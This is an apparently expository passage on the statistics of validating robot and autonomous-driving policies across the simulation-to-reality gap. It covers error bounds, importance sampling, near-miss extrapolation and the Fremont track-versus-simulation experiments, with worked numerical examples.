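The factor $K$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change with its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives it a central role in multi-step prediction error. If each step adds an error of 1 mm, the total after 300 steps is 9.5 cm for $K=0.99$, 30 cm for $K=1$, 1.9 m for $K=1.01$ and 45 km for $K=1.05$. $K$ falls below 1 when a system corrects its own deviations, as a car does when it steers back to the middle of its lane, and rises above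 1 when deviations grow, as they do when a robot loses its balance.

### Recording the largest one-step error

Akella and colleagues also measured their one-step errors as distances. To make the samples nearly independent, they sent the robot to a random point before each random command and left the command running for a while afterwards. On the Robotarium, the largest error in 600 samples was 0.198, combining position in metres and heading in radians. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of further samples would fall below that value, and a larger set of 2,400 samples was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, the corresponding figure was 97%, based on 100 samples.

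The recorded error of 0.198 is larger than any movement the Robotarium model predicts in one step. A step lasts 0.033 seconds, in which a robot can drive at most 0.7 cm and turn about 0.1 radians.

Akella and colleagues added random disturbances of up to this size to the simulator and ran each controller through hundreds of random layouts of obstacles and goals. They went through at least ten sets of controllers until one had a success rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence. Trying that many candidates weakens the confidence, for the reason Vincent and colleagues give. The final controllers then completed all 40 Robotarium trials and all 10 trials with the four-legged robot. Based on these trials alone, the real failure rate is below about 7% on the Robotarium and 26% on the four-legged robot, at 95% confidence.

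The 99.5% guarantee applies to a single step, not to a whole run. The simulated Robotarium runs lasted up to 200 steps, and $200\times0.5\%=100\%$, so every 200-step run could contain a step with an error above the bound without violating the guarantee. To guarantee that at most 1% of runs contain such a step, the failure probability per step would have to be 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 samples instead of 600. This still assumes that the controller encounters states and commands as often as the sampling did.

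The disturbances also have random directions, but real errors may not. A robot with one slightly worn wheel drifts to the same side at every step. At 1 mm per step, it is 20 cm off after 200 steps, whereas random disturbances of 1 mm would typically add up to about 1.4 cm.

### Simulation-gap functions

A single worst-case error bound is crude if the model is accurate in most states and inaccurate in a few. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces it with a function $\gamma(x,u)$ that bounds the error for each state $x$ and command $u$. The main example is the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. Its state is its heading and its position in a 4 m by 4 m square.

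They covered the state space with sample points so that every state lies within $r=0.017$ of a sample point. At each point they tried 441 combinations of speed and turning rate. For each combination, they computed the next state once from simple equations of motion, ran Gazebo 1,000 times for 0.01 seconds each, and averaged the results. An optimizer then found the smallest $\gamma$ of a fixed form that lies above the difference between the two at every sample point.

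To cover the states in between, they assume that nearby states lead to nearby next states, with a Lipschitz constant $L$ that they estimate from the data. This adds $Lr$ to the limit. They add another margin for sampling noise. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of $N$ runs with variance at most $M$ misses the true average by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $M/(\delta^2N)$. They add up these probabilities over the three state variables and report 95.95% confidence for the TurtleBot. For a pendulum in another simulator, PyBullet, they report 93.8%.

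The TurtleBot figure doesn't follow from the values printed in the paper. For each position coordinate, the paper gives $M=0.007$, $\delta=0.01$ and $N=1{,}000$. These values make the first chance of error 7%, but the paper reports 0.28%. With all the printed values, the formulas give a confidence of about 57%. One of the values may be a misprint.

Whatever the right figure is, it measures confidence that $\gamma$ covers the difference between the equations and Gazebo's average next state, not the share of runs that succeed. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, so the confidence doesn't hold for all the steps of a run at once.

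The controller that Sangeerth and colleagues designed with this allowance reached its target without a collision in all 1,000 Gazebo runs. The controller from the same team's earlier paper, *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), which treated the simulator as deterministic, crashed in 44 of 1,000. In the pendulum test, the earlier controller let the pendulum leave its permitted range, while the new one kept the average of 1,000 runs inside it. These results are good evidence that randomness in the simulator matters. But the theorem covers only the average path, which can avoid an obstacle that some individual runs hit. Sangeerth and colleagues leave the true path for future work.

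A larger limitation is that these tests use a simulator, Gazebo or PyBullet, in place of the real world. They measure the gap between textbook equations and the simulator, so applying the results to a real robot assumes that the simulator closely approximates reality. The team plans to measure the gap with real data.

### Where the assumptions fail

Contact can make the Lipschitz constant very large. Suppose a car clears a bollard by 1 mm, but would have hit it and lost 5 m/s if it had been 1 mm further over. The Lipschitz constant is then at least 5,000 per second. With sample points 0.017 m away, the smoothness margin would be 85 m/s, which covers any speed the car can reach. Sangeerth and colleagues call their assumption "not restrictive" because they can estimate the constant from data, but a finite sample can easily miss a jump that happens within a millimetre.

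Their method can still work when any contact counts as a failure, because the dynamics only have to be smooth up to the first touch. This suits the TurtleBot, but not a robot that has to walk or pick things up. In Acosta, Yang and Posa's *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), three popular simulators reproduced a cube landing on a table surprisingly well when it didn't bounce, but they generally failed to reproduce bounces. For a two-legged robot landing from a jump, the simulators reproduced the overall motion well, but differences between the modelled and real robot limited their accuracy.

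All these methods require the full state before and after a step. Akella and colleagues could read it directly from their robots, but on a road it includes the tyres' grip and what other drivers intend to do. Estimating the gap functions also requires starting from any chosen state many times. Covering the pendulum's states at the spacing the team used takes roughly 12,500 points. With 21 torques and 1,000 repeats of each, this is about 260 million steps, or 15 days of motion on a real pendulum, not counting the time to reset it after every step.

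The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The case studies have two or three. A car among five others has at least 24, if each vehicle has a position, a heading and a speed, and a grid with only ten values per variable would have $10^{24}$ points. A coarser grid loosens the bound. In the 2024 paper, sampling the pendulum five times more finely, with about 25 times as many points, cut the largest gap in angular velocity from 0.20 to 0.056. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network for $\gamma$, so nobody has to guess its form. Data collection and optimization still took about a day and a half for a robot with two state variables. The margin for unsampled points was about 0.2 m, more than the 0.11 m limit on the network's output at the sampled points.

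The number of random samples Akella and colleagues need depends only on the guarantee they want, not on the number of variables. However, their method gives a probability per step rather than a limit that holds everywhere.

**Learned perception.** A policy that drives from camera images doesn't receive the state at all. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave differences in perception out of their analysis for simplicity. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, include them. They pass the real and the simulated image of the same state through the policy's encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, and take the largest distance $\epsilon_f$ between the two outputs. If the probabilities of the policy's actions change by at most $L_\pi$ per unit of that distance, the real and simulated runs choose different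 actions with probability at most $L_\pi\epsilon_f$ per step. For a failure rate, the argument from the accumulation bound then gives

$$|\text{real rate}-\text{simulated rate}|\le H(\epsilon+L_\pi\epsilon_f).$$

Mahajan and Zhang prove a longer version for rewards, but they test their learning method only in simulation, with changing camera angles. To measure $\epsilon_f$ on a road, developers would need a real and a simulated image of every state, including the dangerous ones.

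Their theory also assumes that each image belongs to only one state. They argue that this isn't too restrictive, because many real tasks come close to it, for example when a camera sees solid objects from different angles, but they list it as a limitation they hope to relax. The assumption fails for the pedestrian behind the van, since the camera image is the same whether or not anyone is standing there.

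## Why rare failures still require real trials

To measure a simulator's error at each time step, engineers need real data from the states where errors matter most, which are usually the rare moments before a crash. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that most data contain little information about a very rare event, and that the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the event gets rarer. Engineers can get around this inside a simulator by making rare events common.

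### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for drawing dangerous situations too often by giving each failure a weight. If situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the scenario distribution and $\tilde p(x)$ in the distribution used for testing, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{\tilde p(x_i)}\,J(x_i),$$

where $J$ is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the simulated rate, as long as the test distribution can produce every failure that the original one can.

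In the invented example, pedestrians stepping out from behind a van add 10 failures per million simulated runs. Suppose all these failures happen when the pedestrian appears less than 8 metres ahead. Pedestrians appear that close in 20 of every million runs, and the policy hits the pedestrian in half of them. A million ordinary runs would produce about ten such failures, so the estimated failure rate would have a relative standard error of 32%.

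Suppose an engineer draws the dangerous situation in half of 1,000 runs, which is 25,000 times its normal rate. Each failure then gets a weight of 1/25,000. About 250 runs fail, so the estimated failure rate is $250/25{,}000/1{,}000$, or 10 per million. The standard error is 5.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 33 million runs to be as precise.

The estimate still depends on how often pedestrians appear that close in the simulator and how often the simulated car then hits them. If the true figures are 80 appearances per million runs and three hits in four, the real rate is 60 per million, as in the original example, but the estimate would still converge on 10 per million.

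Importance sampling can also miss failures that the simulator does produce. The other 500 runs in the example cover everything else, where lane-following and left turns add 18 failures per million. The chance of seeing at least one of these in 500 runs is about 1%, so the estimated total simulated rate will usually be 10 per million instead of 28, with the same reassuringly small standard error.

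Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen without any warning in the usual diagnostics. Their example has two separate regions of failure, which we can picture as gusts of wind from the left and the right. Suppose the strength of a gust follows a bell curve, and a car leaves its lane if a gust from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations or one from the right exceeds 3. The true failure rate is about 1,380 per million, almost all of it from the right. An engineer who knows only about the failures from the left might centre the test distribution on a left-hand gust of 4 standard deviations. A strong enough gust from the right would then turn up about once in 800 billion runs, so 10,000 runs would give an estimate of about 32 per million, with a standard error of about 2% of that.

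Arief and colleagues' remedy is to train a classifier to outline the region of failure, deliberately make the outline too large, and estimate the probability of the larger region, so the result should err on the high side. Their guarantee assumes that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This holds for gusts of wind, but a car that cuts in very fast can be less dangerous than one that cuts in slowly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that limits the error after a finite number of runs. Both methods estimate only the simulated rate.

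### How much sampling saves

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a complete driving system this way, including the neural networks that process its camera images. The simulated car drove along 2 km of Californian motorway with five others, controlled by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The sampler could change about 500 variables, including the cars' positions, speeds and driving styles. It drew a batch of runs, shifted the distribution towards the most dangerous ones, and repeated this many times. By the end, it was generating runs in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

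The learned sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision, the time left before an impact if the cars continue as they are, fell below a chosen threshold. They also report a speed-up over real-world testing of 10 to 300 times the number of processors, because each processor could simulate driving up to 30 times faster than real time.

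The sampler's estimates were not perfect even as estimates of the simulated rate. The researchers compared them with 1.3 million ordinary runs of one of their two driving policies. The sampler's estimate was lower at three of the four thresholds. At one of these it was 1,080 events per million, against 1,330 in the ordinary runs, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, but the estimates would also be too low if the sampler had missed some regions where failures occur.

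Importance sampling is harder on longer drives because the weight of a run is the product of a ratio for every random choice along the way. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 per step, the squared weight averages about 1.6 after 10 steps and 2.3 million after 300. Liu and Feng cite this exponential growth as the reason most importance-sampling tests cover only short segments of driving with a few other road users.

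Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues addressed the rarity of failures in a 2023 study in *Nature* using dense reinforcement learning. They trained the simulated drivers around the tested car to perform dangerous manoeuvres, and removed uneventful stretches from the training data. Liu and Feng had earlier explained that uneventful moments contribute nothing on average to the signal a neural network learns from, but add noise. If one moment in a million matters, and noise is the same at every moment, dropping the rest reduces the variance of the signal a millionfold.

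The reported savings differ by source. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% cut in test miles, a factor of 10,000, though its headline puts the savings in time and cost at a factor of 1,000. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000. These figures are compatible if the saving varies between tests, but they all describe how much sooner an estimate becomes precise, not how close it is to a real crash rate. In the invented example, even a 100,000-fold speed-up would only bring the developer to 28 per million sooner, when the real rate is 104.

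### Two worlds with the same simulator

No amount of simulation can close that gap. We can prove this by comparing two possible worlds. In world A, reality behaves exactly like the simulator. World B is the same, except that in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of real runs the policy fails because of something the simulator cannot produce. For example, reflective film on the back of a lorry might make a car's lidar (laser scanner) register an empty road. The developer has the same simulator in both worlds.

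As with the two possible worlds in the domain adaptation example, no analysis of simulated results can tell A and B apart. Real runs can, but only if the extra failure occurs. The chance that $n$ real runs never include it is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and in that case their results look exactly as they would in A. So if a test passes the policy with probability $a$ in world A, it passes the policy in world B with probability at least

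$$a\,(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose a test must always pass the policy in A and wrongly pass it in B at most 5% of the time. Then $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ must be at most 0.05, so by the rule of three the developer again needs about $3/\varepsilon$ clean real runs. Ruling out a hidden failure that occurs once in a million runs takes about three million clean runs, or 25,000 hours of driving at 30 seconds per run. Even a test that rejects a good policy half the time needs about $2.3/\varepsilon$ runs.

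*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a pilot project with 300 incident-free runs. At best, those runs support the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 100, and the evidence is weaker if the trials depend on each other.

A developer may have good reasons to think that world B is unlikely, such as decades of experience with lidar. The proof doesn't rule out using these reasons, but the confidence then comes from them and not from the simulated runs, so a safety case has to state and defend them separately.

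The problem arises in experiments as well as in proofs. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) studies simulators learned from examples of a system's behaviour, and checks that accept or reject them by comparing their predictions with samples. When the examples omitted one mode of behaviour, the check accepted the simulators built by every method tested, including a language model and linear regression. A planner that relied on these simulators lost nearly all the available reward.

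### Too little data where it matters

Comparing a simulator with reality mostly tests it on ordinary driving. In the invented example, 10,000 real runs would include about 8,000 of following a car in lane and 200 with a pedestrian. The policy fails in 3,000 per million real pedestrian runs and 1,000 per million simulated ones, so in 200 runs we would expect 0.6 failures in reality and 0.2 in simulation, a difference too small to detect. Developers would need about 167,000 real runs to expect ten pedestrian failures, and most of those runs would be lane-following, where the simulator was already accurate.

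The same applies to the simulated people around the car. Liu and Feng note that a traffic model has to predict dangerous behaviour with probabilities of around one in a million, where a small absolute error can have serious consequences. If real drivers run a red light in front of the car four times per million runs and simulated ones do so twice, the error of two in a million would hardly affect any ordinary measure of the model's accuracy, but it would halve the number of simulated crashes of this kind.

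Sun and colleagues' simulator, TeraSim, therefore adds dangerous behaviour from a list. Each entry has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability, which the team can adjust to match real crash statistics. For example, an entry might make a driver fail to react when a slower car is less than 20 metres ahead. The entries can combine in ways that nobody scripted. In one run, a car cut in front of the tested car, which braked to a halt and then moved off so slowly that another car hit it from behind. But somebody first had to think of both the cut-in and the inattentive driver. Staged tests on a track have the same limitation.

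TeraSim also produced a crash rate for Autoware, an open-source driving system: one crash per 240 miles, about 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. Sun and colleagues gave the software the correct positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. Autoware therefore could not fail to detect a pedestrian, so the crash rate does not measure how often such failures would cause crashes. In the 2023 study, real cars drove on test tracks among virtual traffic. This tests the cars' brakes and tyres, but not whether their sensors would have detected physical cars in the same places.

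### Assuming a cap on the probability ratio

Several methods reduce the number of real runs needed, but each relies on an assumption that rules out some version of world B. The simplest assumption is the cap $B$ in the ratio-type bound, which limits how much more likely any run can be in reality than in the simulator. A developer who simply assumes a value for $B$ doesn't need to observe any real failures.

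The lorry in world B violates any such cap, because the simulator gives it a probability of zero. Assuming a cap therefore means assuming that the simulator can produce every failure that reality can. Germain and colleagues cover the exceptions with a separate term, $\eta$, which is at most the share of real runs that the simulator cannot produce. A developer could try to measure this share from recordings, which any car can collect and which need not contain failures. But showing that the share is below one in a million again takes about three million recordings. Somebody also has to notice the scenes that the simulator could not have produced, and the lorry with the reflective film would look ordinary on video.

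The assumption is especially doubtful for simulators that generate scenes with AI. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) notes that some common kinds of generator turn a small set of random numbers into a complex output such as an image. Their outputs probably cover only a thin slice of the possible images, as a line on a sheet of paper covers none of its area. Almost all real images would then fall outside the slice, where the ratio is infinite.

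### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so analysts can study their distribution and extend it to crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual method. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large or small values, which shows that the tails of many different distributions approach the same few shapes. The analyst collects encounters with a time to collision below some threshold $u$, fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to them, and reads off the probability that the time to collision reaches zero. If a share $\zeta$ of runs falls below the threshold, the crash probability is

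$$\zeta\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the tail and $\xi$ its shape. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $\zeta e^{-u/\sigma}$.

This needs no recorded crashes, but the result is very sensitive to the shape. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a time to collision below 2 seconds and $\sigma$ is 0.25 seconds.

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated crashes per million runs |
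|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 |

Collecting 100 near misses would take about 100,000 runs and give a standard error of about 0.1 for $\xi$. The data could not reliably separate these three rows, although the highest estimate is 28,000 times the lowest. With 10,000 near misses the standard error falls to 0.01, but collecting them would take ten million runs, more than the three million needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate directly.

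*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) finds the same weakness in published estimates, whose accuracy depends heavily on the analyst's choices, including how to measure near misses. According to the paper, the main threat to the method is that the theory's mathematical conditions may not hold in a given case.

Researchers have applied the method to data from self-driving cars. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used the method to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) uses recordings from Waymo's sensors and compares the estimated number of near misses with the observed number. This comparison checks the curve only where there are data, not the part that extends to crashes.

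Near misses on real roads reflect real tyres and real drivers, so the method can reveal some errors in a simulator. If the real car brakes later than the simulated one, its near misses will be closer. But the extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. A car that cannot detect the lorry in world B does not brake at all, and if the analyst takes the near misses from the car's own sensors, close passes by that lorry will be missing too. Near misses from a simulator are even less useful here, because their tail reflects only the simulator.

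### Testing the parts separately

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if both its camera and its lidar miss them, and each misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million. Engineers can support each one-in-1,000 claim with about 3,000 trials without a miss, so they need about 6,000 trials instead of the three million it would take to test the combined rate directly.

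Testing the sensors separately takes fewer trials only if they fail independently. If both sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps someone lying on the road in dark clothing, they fail together at least 100 times per million. More than half the time, 6,000 separate trials would include no such person. To find a shared failure that rare, the engineers would have to test both sensors on the same 30,000 pedestrians.

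O'Kelly and colleagues give another reason to test the whole car, which is that flaws in complex systems often occur where components meet, because nobody specified exactly what each component should expect from the others. A planner might work perfectly when given correct object positions, as in the Autoware test, but brake too late when the positions arrive a fraction of a second late. Component tests would catch the lidar failure in world B only if the test set happened to include a lorry with reflective film.

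### Aiming the real trials

Engineers can also use the simulator to decide which real trials to run. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, observe that importance sampling in robotics usually works this way, with the simulator guiding where to collect real data. If the trials make the trigger of a failure $k$ times as common as in deployment, ruling out that failure at probability $\varepsilon$ takes about

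$$\frac{3}{k\,\varepsilon}$$

clean trials. With $k=1{,}000$, that is 3,000 trials for a failure with a probability of one in a million.

This works well for dangers the simulator includes but models inaccurately. In the invented example, a team that stages only pedestrian encounters, as varied as those on the road, would see ten failures in about 3,300 trials instead of 167,000, and would learn that the car fails three times as often as the simulator predicted. Because the trials are real, they provide much stronger evidence than more simulated runs would.

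But it assumes that failures happen where the simulator predicts danger. The simulator gives no reason to stage a lorry with reflective film, and if the staged trials never include one, $k$ is zero and no number of trials is enough. One safeguard is to take some trials from ordinary deployment, without selecting them. If these make up 10% of the total, though, ruling out a hidden one-in-a-million failure takes 30 million trials, because only the unselected ones count towards it.

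*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) chooses each new trial using a statistical model fitted to the results so far, with a total budget of 100 to 150 trials. That many trials can reveal a good variety of failures, but they cannot show that one-in-a-million failures are absent. Pairing real trials with simulated ones can also reduce the number of real trials needed. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this to estimate average performance, but leaves measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

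The number of real runs needed also depends on how far the policy's real failure rate is below the required limit. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) analyses this for policies trained in simulation. No amount of data can certify a policy that is unsafe in reality. For a safe policy, a larger sim-to-real gap reduces the guaranteed margin below the limit and raises the paper's bound on the real data needed. Developers can compensate by training the policy to meet a stricter limit in simulation. The paper's experiments use simulated benchmarks in place of reality, with budgets of 1 million to 10 million "real" time steps.

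The closer a car's real failure rate is to the allowed limit, the more runs it takes to show that the car meets it. Suppose a developer must show with 95% confidence that a car fails at most 10 times per million runs. If the car never fails, 300,000 runs are enough. If its real rate is 5 per million, the developer needs about 2 million runs for an 80% chance of passing the test. At 8 per million, the developer needs about 14 million.

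## The same driving tests in simulation and on the track

Running the same test in simulation and on a track can show how often the simulator gets the outcome wrong. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated more than a thousand encounters with a pedestrian and chose seven to stage on a closed track.

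### One crossing, simulated and staged

In every test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers define a test case: the delay between the car setting off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the stop (1 to 3 seconds). Fremont and colleagues drew each number uniformly from its range. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so an unsafe run can be a near-collision in front of the car or a harmless pass beside it.

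The simulator contained a copy of the track, built from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, drove both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe.

For the track, the team chose two cases that were unsafe in simulation and five that were safe. Three of the safe cases were marginal, meaning that cases with similar timings had been unsafe. The other two were robustly safe, with only safe cases around them. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half a day for about 25 runs.

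| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
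| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, one of which ended with the car hitting the dummy. The other cases stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs. In the exception, the car passed 1.94 metres from the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The 5.85 metres was the second-largest simulated distance of the seven, so the simulated distance alone did not indicate a risk.

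In 17 of the 23 track runs, the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than the simulated one, so the simulator was not too lenient on average. But the real distances varied widely between runs of the same case, which a single simulated distance cannot show. In the second marginal case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. In the first unsafe case, one track run came within a centimetre of the simulated distance and another differed from it by almost four metres. The rate of rare failures depends on this spread, which a simulator can get wrong even if its average distance is right.

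Some of the spread came from the staging, because the platform could not start automatically when the car set off and someone had to start it by hand at the end of a countdown. In six of the seven cases, the first track run was also the closest. If the order of the runs made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.6%. Nobody predicted the pattern, so it is weaker evidence than that number suggests, but it is a reason to doubt that the runs were independent.

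The team replayed the logs and found a likely cause for each unsafe run. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, including the pass at 1.94 metres, it kept switching between yielding and going ahead. The simulator ran the same planning software. When a planner switches like this, a small difference in timing can become a large difference in distance, so even an accurate model of the car and the road might not have reproduced these runs.

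### How far apart the paths were

To separate the simulator's errors from errors in staging the track tests, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated each run five times, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track logs. Apollo would not drive from the car's recorded starting position, so they moved that position slightly. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. The distance is 1 if two paths differ by 1 metre at a single point, or if they are identical but 1 second apart.

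Four runs had accurate position data. The distance between the real and simulated paths ranged from 5.1 to 10.9 and was largest in the run with the collision. The five simulations of each run also differed from each other, by 1.1 to 3.7 on average. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A second measure, which averages the deviation along the whole path, gave 0.9 to 1.4 between real and simulated runs and 0.2 to 0.4 among the simulations.

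Gaps this large make it hard to use simulation to guarantee how the real car will behave. If the real car can be 5 metres from its simulated position, the simulated car has to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee that the real car obeys the 2.5-metre rule, but the largest simulated distance in the seven cases was 5.95 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to find useful track tests, but not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

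### From 23 runs to a real rate

Six of the 23 track runs were unsafe, or 26%, but this is not an estimate of the real rate for this crossing. Cases that were unsafe in simulation made up 8 of the 23 track runs and only 2% of the simulated cases. Weighting the results back to the simulated shares gives

$$0.02\times\tfrac{5}{8}+0.98\times\tfrac{1}{15}\approx 0.0125+0.065=0.078.$$

The estimated real failure rate is therefore about 8%, four times the simulated rate of 2%. About 84% of the estimated real failures come from cases that were safe in simulation.

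| Outcome in simulation | Share of simulated cases | Unsafe track runs | Adds to the real rate | Range, using 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2% | 5 of 8 | 1.25 points | 0.6 to 1.8 points |
| Safe | 98% | 1 of 15 | 6.5 points | 0.3 to 27 points |

With one unsafe run in 15, the share of simulated-safe cases that are unsafe in reality has a 95% upper bound of about 28% and a 95% lower bound of about 0.3%. If we take the 5 of 8 at face value, the real rate could be from 1.6% to 29%, a range that includes the simulated rate.

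The 8% is only an illustration, because the team chose the cases by hand. Ten of the 15 runs came from marginal cases, which probably make up a small part of all the safe ones. If marginal cases were 10% of the simulated total and robustly safe ones 88%, the estimate would be $0.0125+0.1\times\tfrac1{10}+0.88\times\tfrac05$, or about 2.3%, almost the same as in simulation. But this estimate depends on five runs of robustly safe cases. None was unsafe, but with so few runs the true unsafe share of such cases could be as high as 45%. For an actual estimate, the team would have to draw the track cases from all the simulated ones, either at random or with known probabilities.

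### False alarms and false confidence

A false alarm is a failure that happens in simulation but not in reality. False confidence is when a test passes in simulation but the car fails in the same situation in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms in its mapping of 235 studies. On the track, three of the eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were false alarms, and one of the 15 other runs showed false confidence.

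Most test designs measure false alarms better, because engineers take the failures they found in simulation to the track to see whether they are real. Every such run helps show what share are false alarms, so about 100 would be enough to estimate that share to within ten percentage points, whether the car fails in simulation once in 50 runs or once in a million.

Measuring false confidence means testing cases that passed in simulation, and most of those pass in reality too. By the rule of three, showing that at most 1% of them fail takes 300 runs without a failure, or 50 to 75 hours at Fremont and colleagues' 10 to 15 minutes per run. Rarer failures require more runs. Engineers also have more incentive to measure false alarms, which waste their time immediately, than false confidence, which does no harm until somebody has an accident.

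The two errors can be very different in size. In the track experiment, 5 of 8 runs confirmed the simulated failure, but by the weighted estimate, cases that were unsafe in simulation account for only 16% of the real unsafe rate. A team that tested only the simulated failures would miss the other 84%. Only the weighted estimate matters for an upper bound on the real rate.

The same simulator can give false confidence in some tests and false alarms in others. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using a physical car at 1:16 scale and its digital twin, a simulated copy of that car. Image corruptions caused more frequent and more severe failures in the physical car than in the simulator, so the simulator gave false confidence. Adversarial examples, small changes to an image designed to mislead a network, worked much better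 in the simulator and so produced false alarms.

Stocco and colleagues also found that the distributions of the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and on the track, although the cars took noticeably different paths. Comparing only the steering commands would not have revealed the difference in paths.

Using each network's uncertainty in simulation to decide which physical tests to run halved the number of physical tests. But the skipped tests were the ones that looked unproblematic in simulation, and any false confidence would be in those same tests.

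### Replacing the simulated parts one at a time

Fremont and colleagues listed many possible causes for the gap, but could not test them separately. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did so with a small car that had a camera and a depth sensor. They ran the same courses in four ways:

- In software-in-the-loop testing, the car, its sensors and the surroundings are all simulated.
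- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives through a real room, but the driving system receives simulated images of it.
- In mixed reality, the driving system receives real sensor data with simulated obstacles inserted into it.
- In real-world testing, nothing is simulated.

The tests covered two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, trained on about 180,000 real images. The modular system finds obstacles in the depth data, plans a path around them and follows it. The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches. The hard course had one obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a room that was not in the end-to-end system's training data, with a different floor and narrower lane markings. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

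| System and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |
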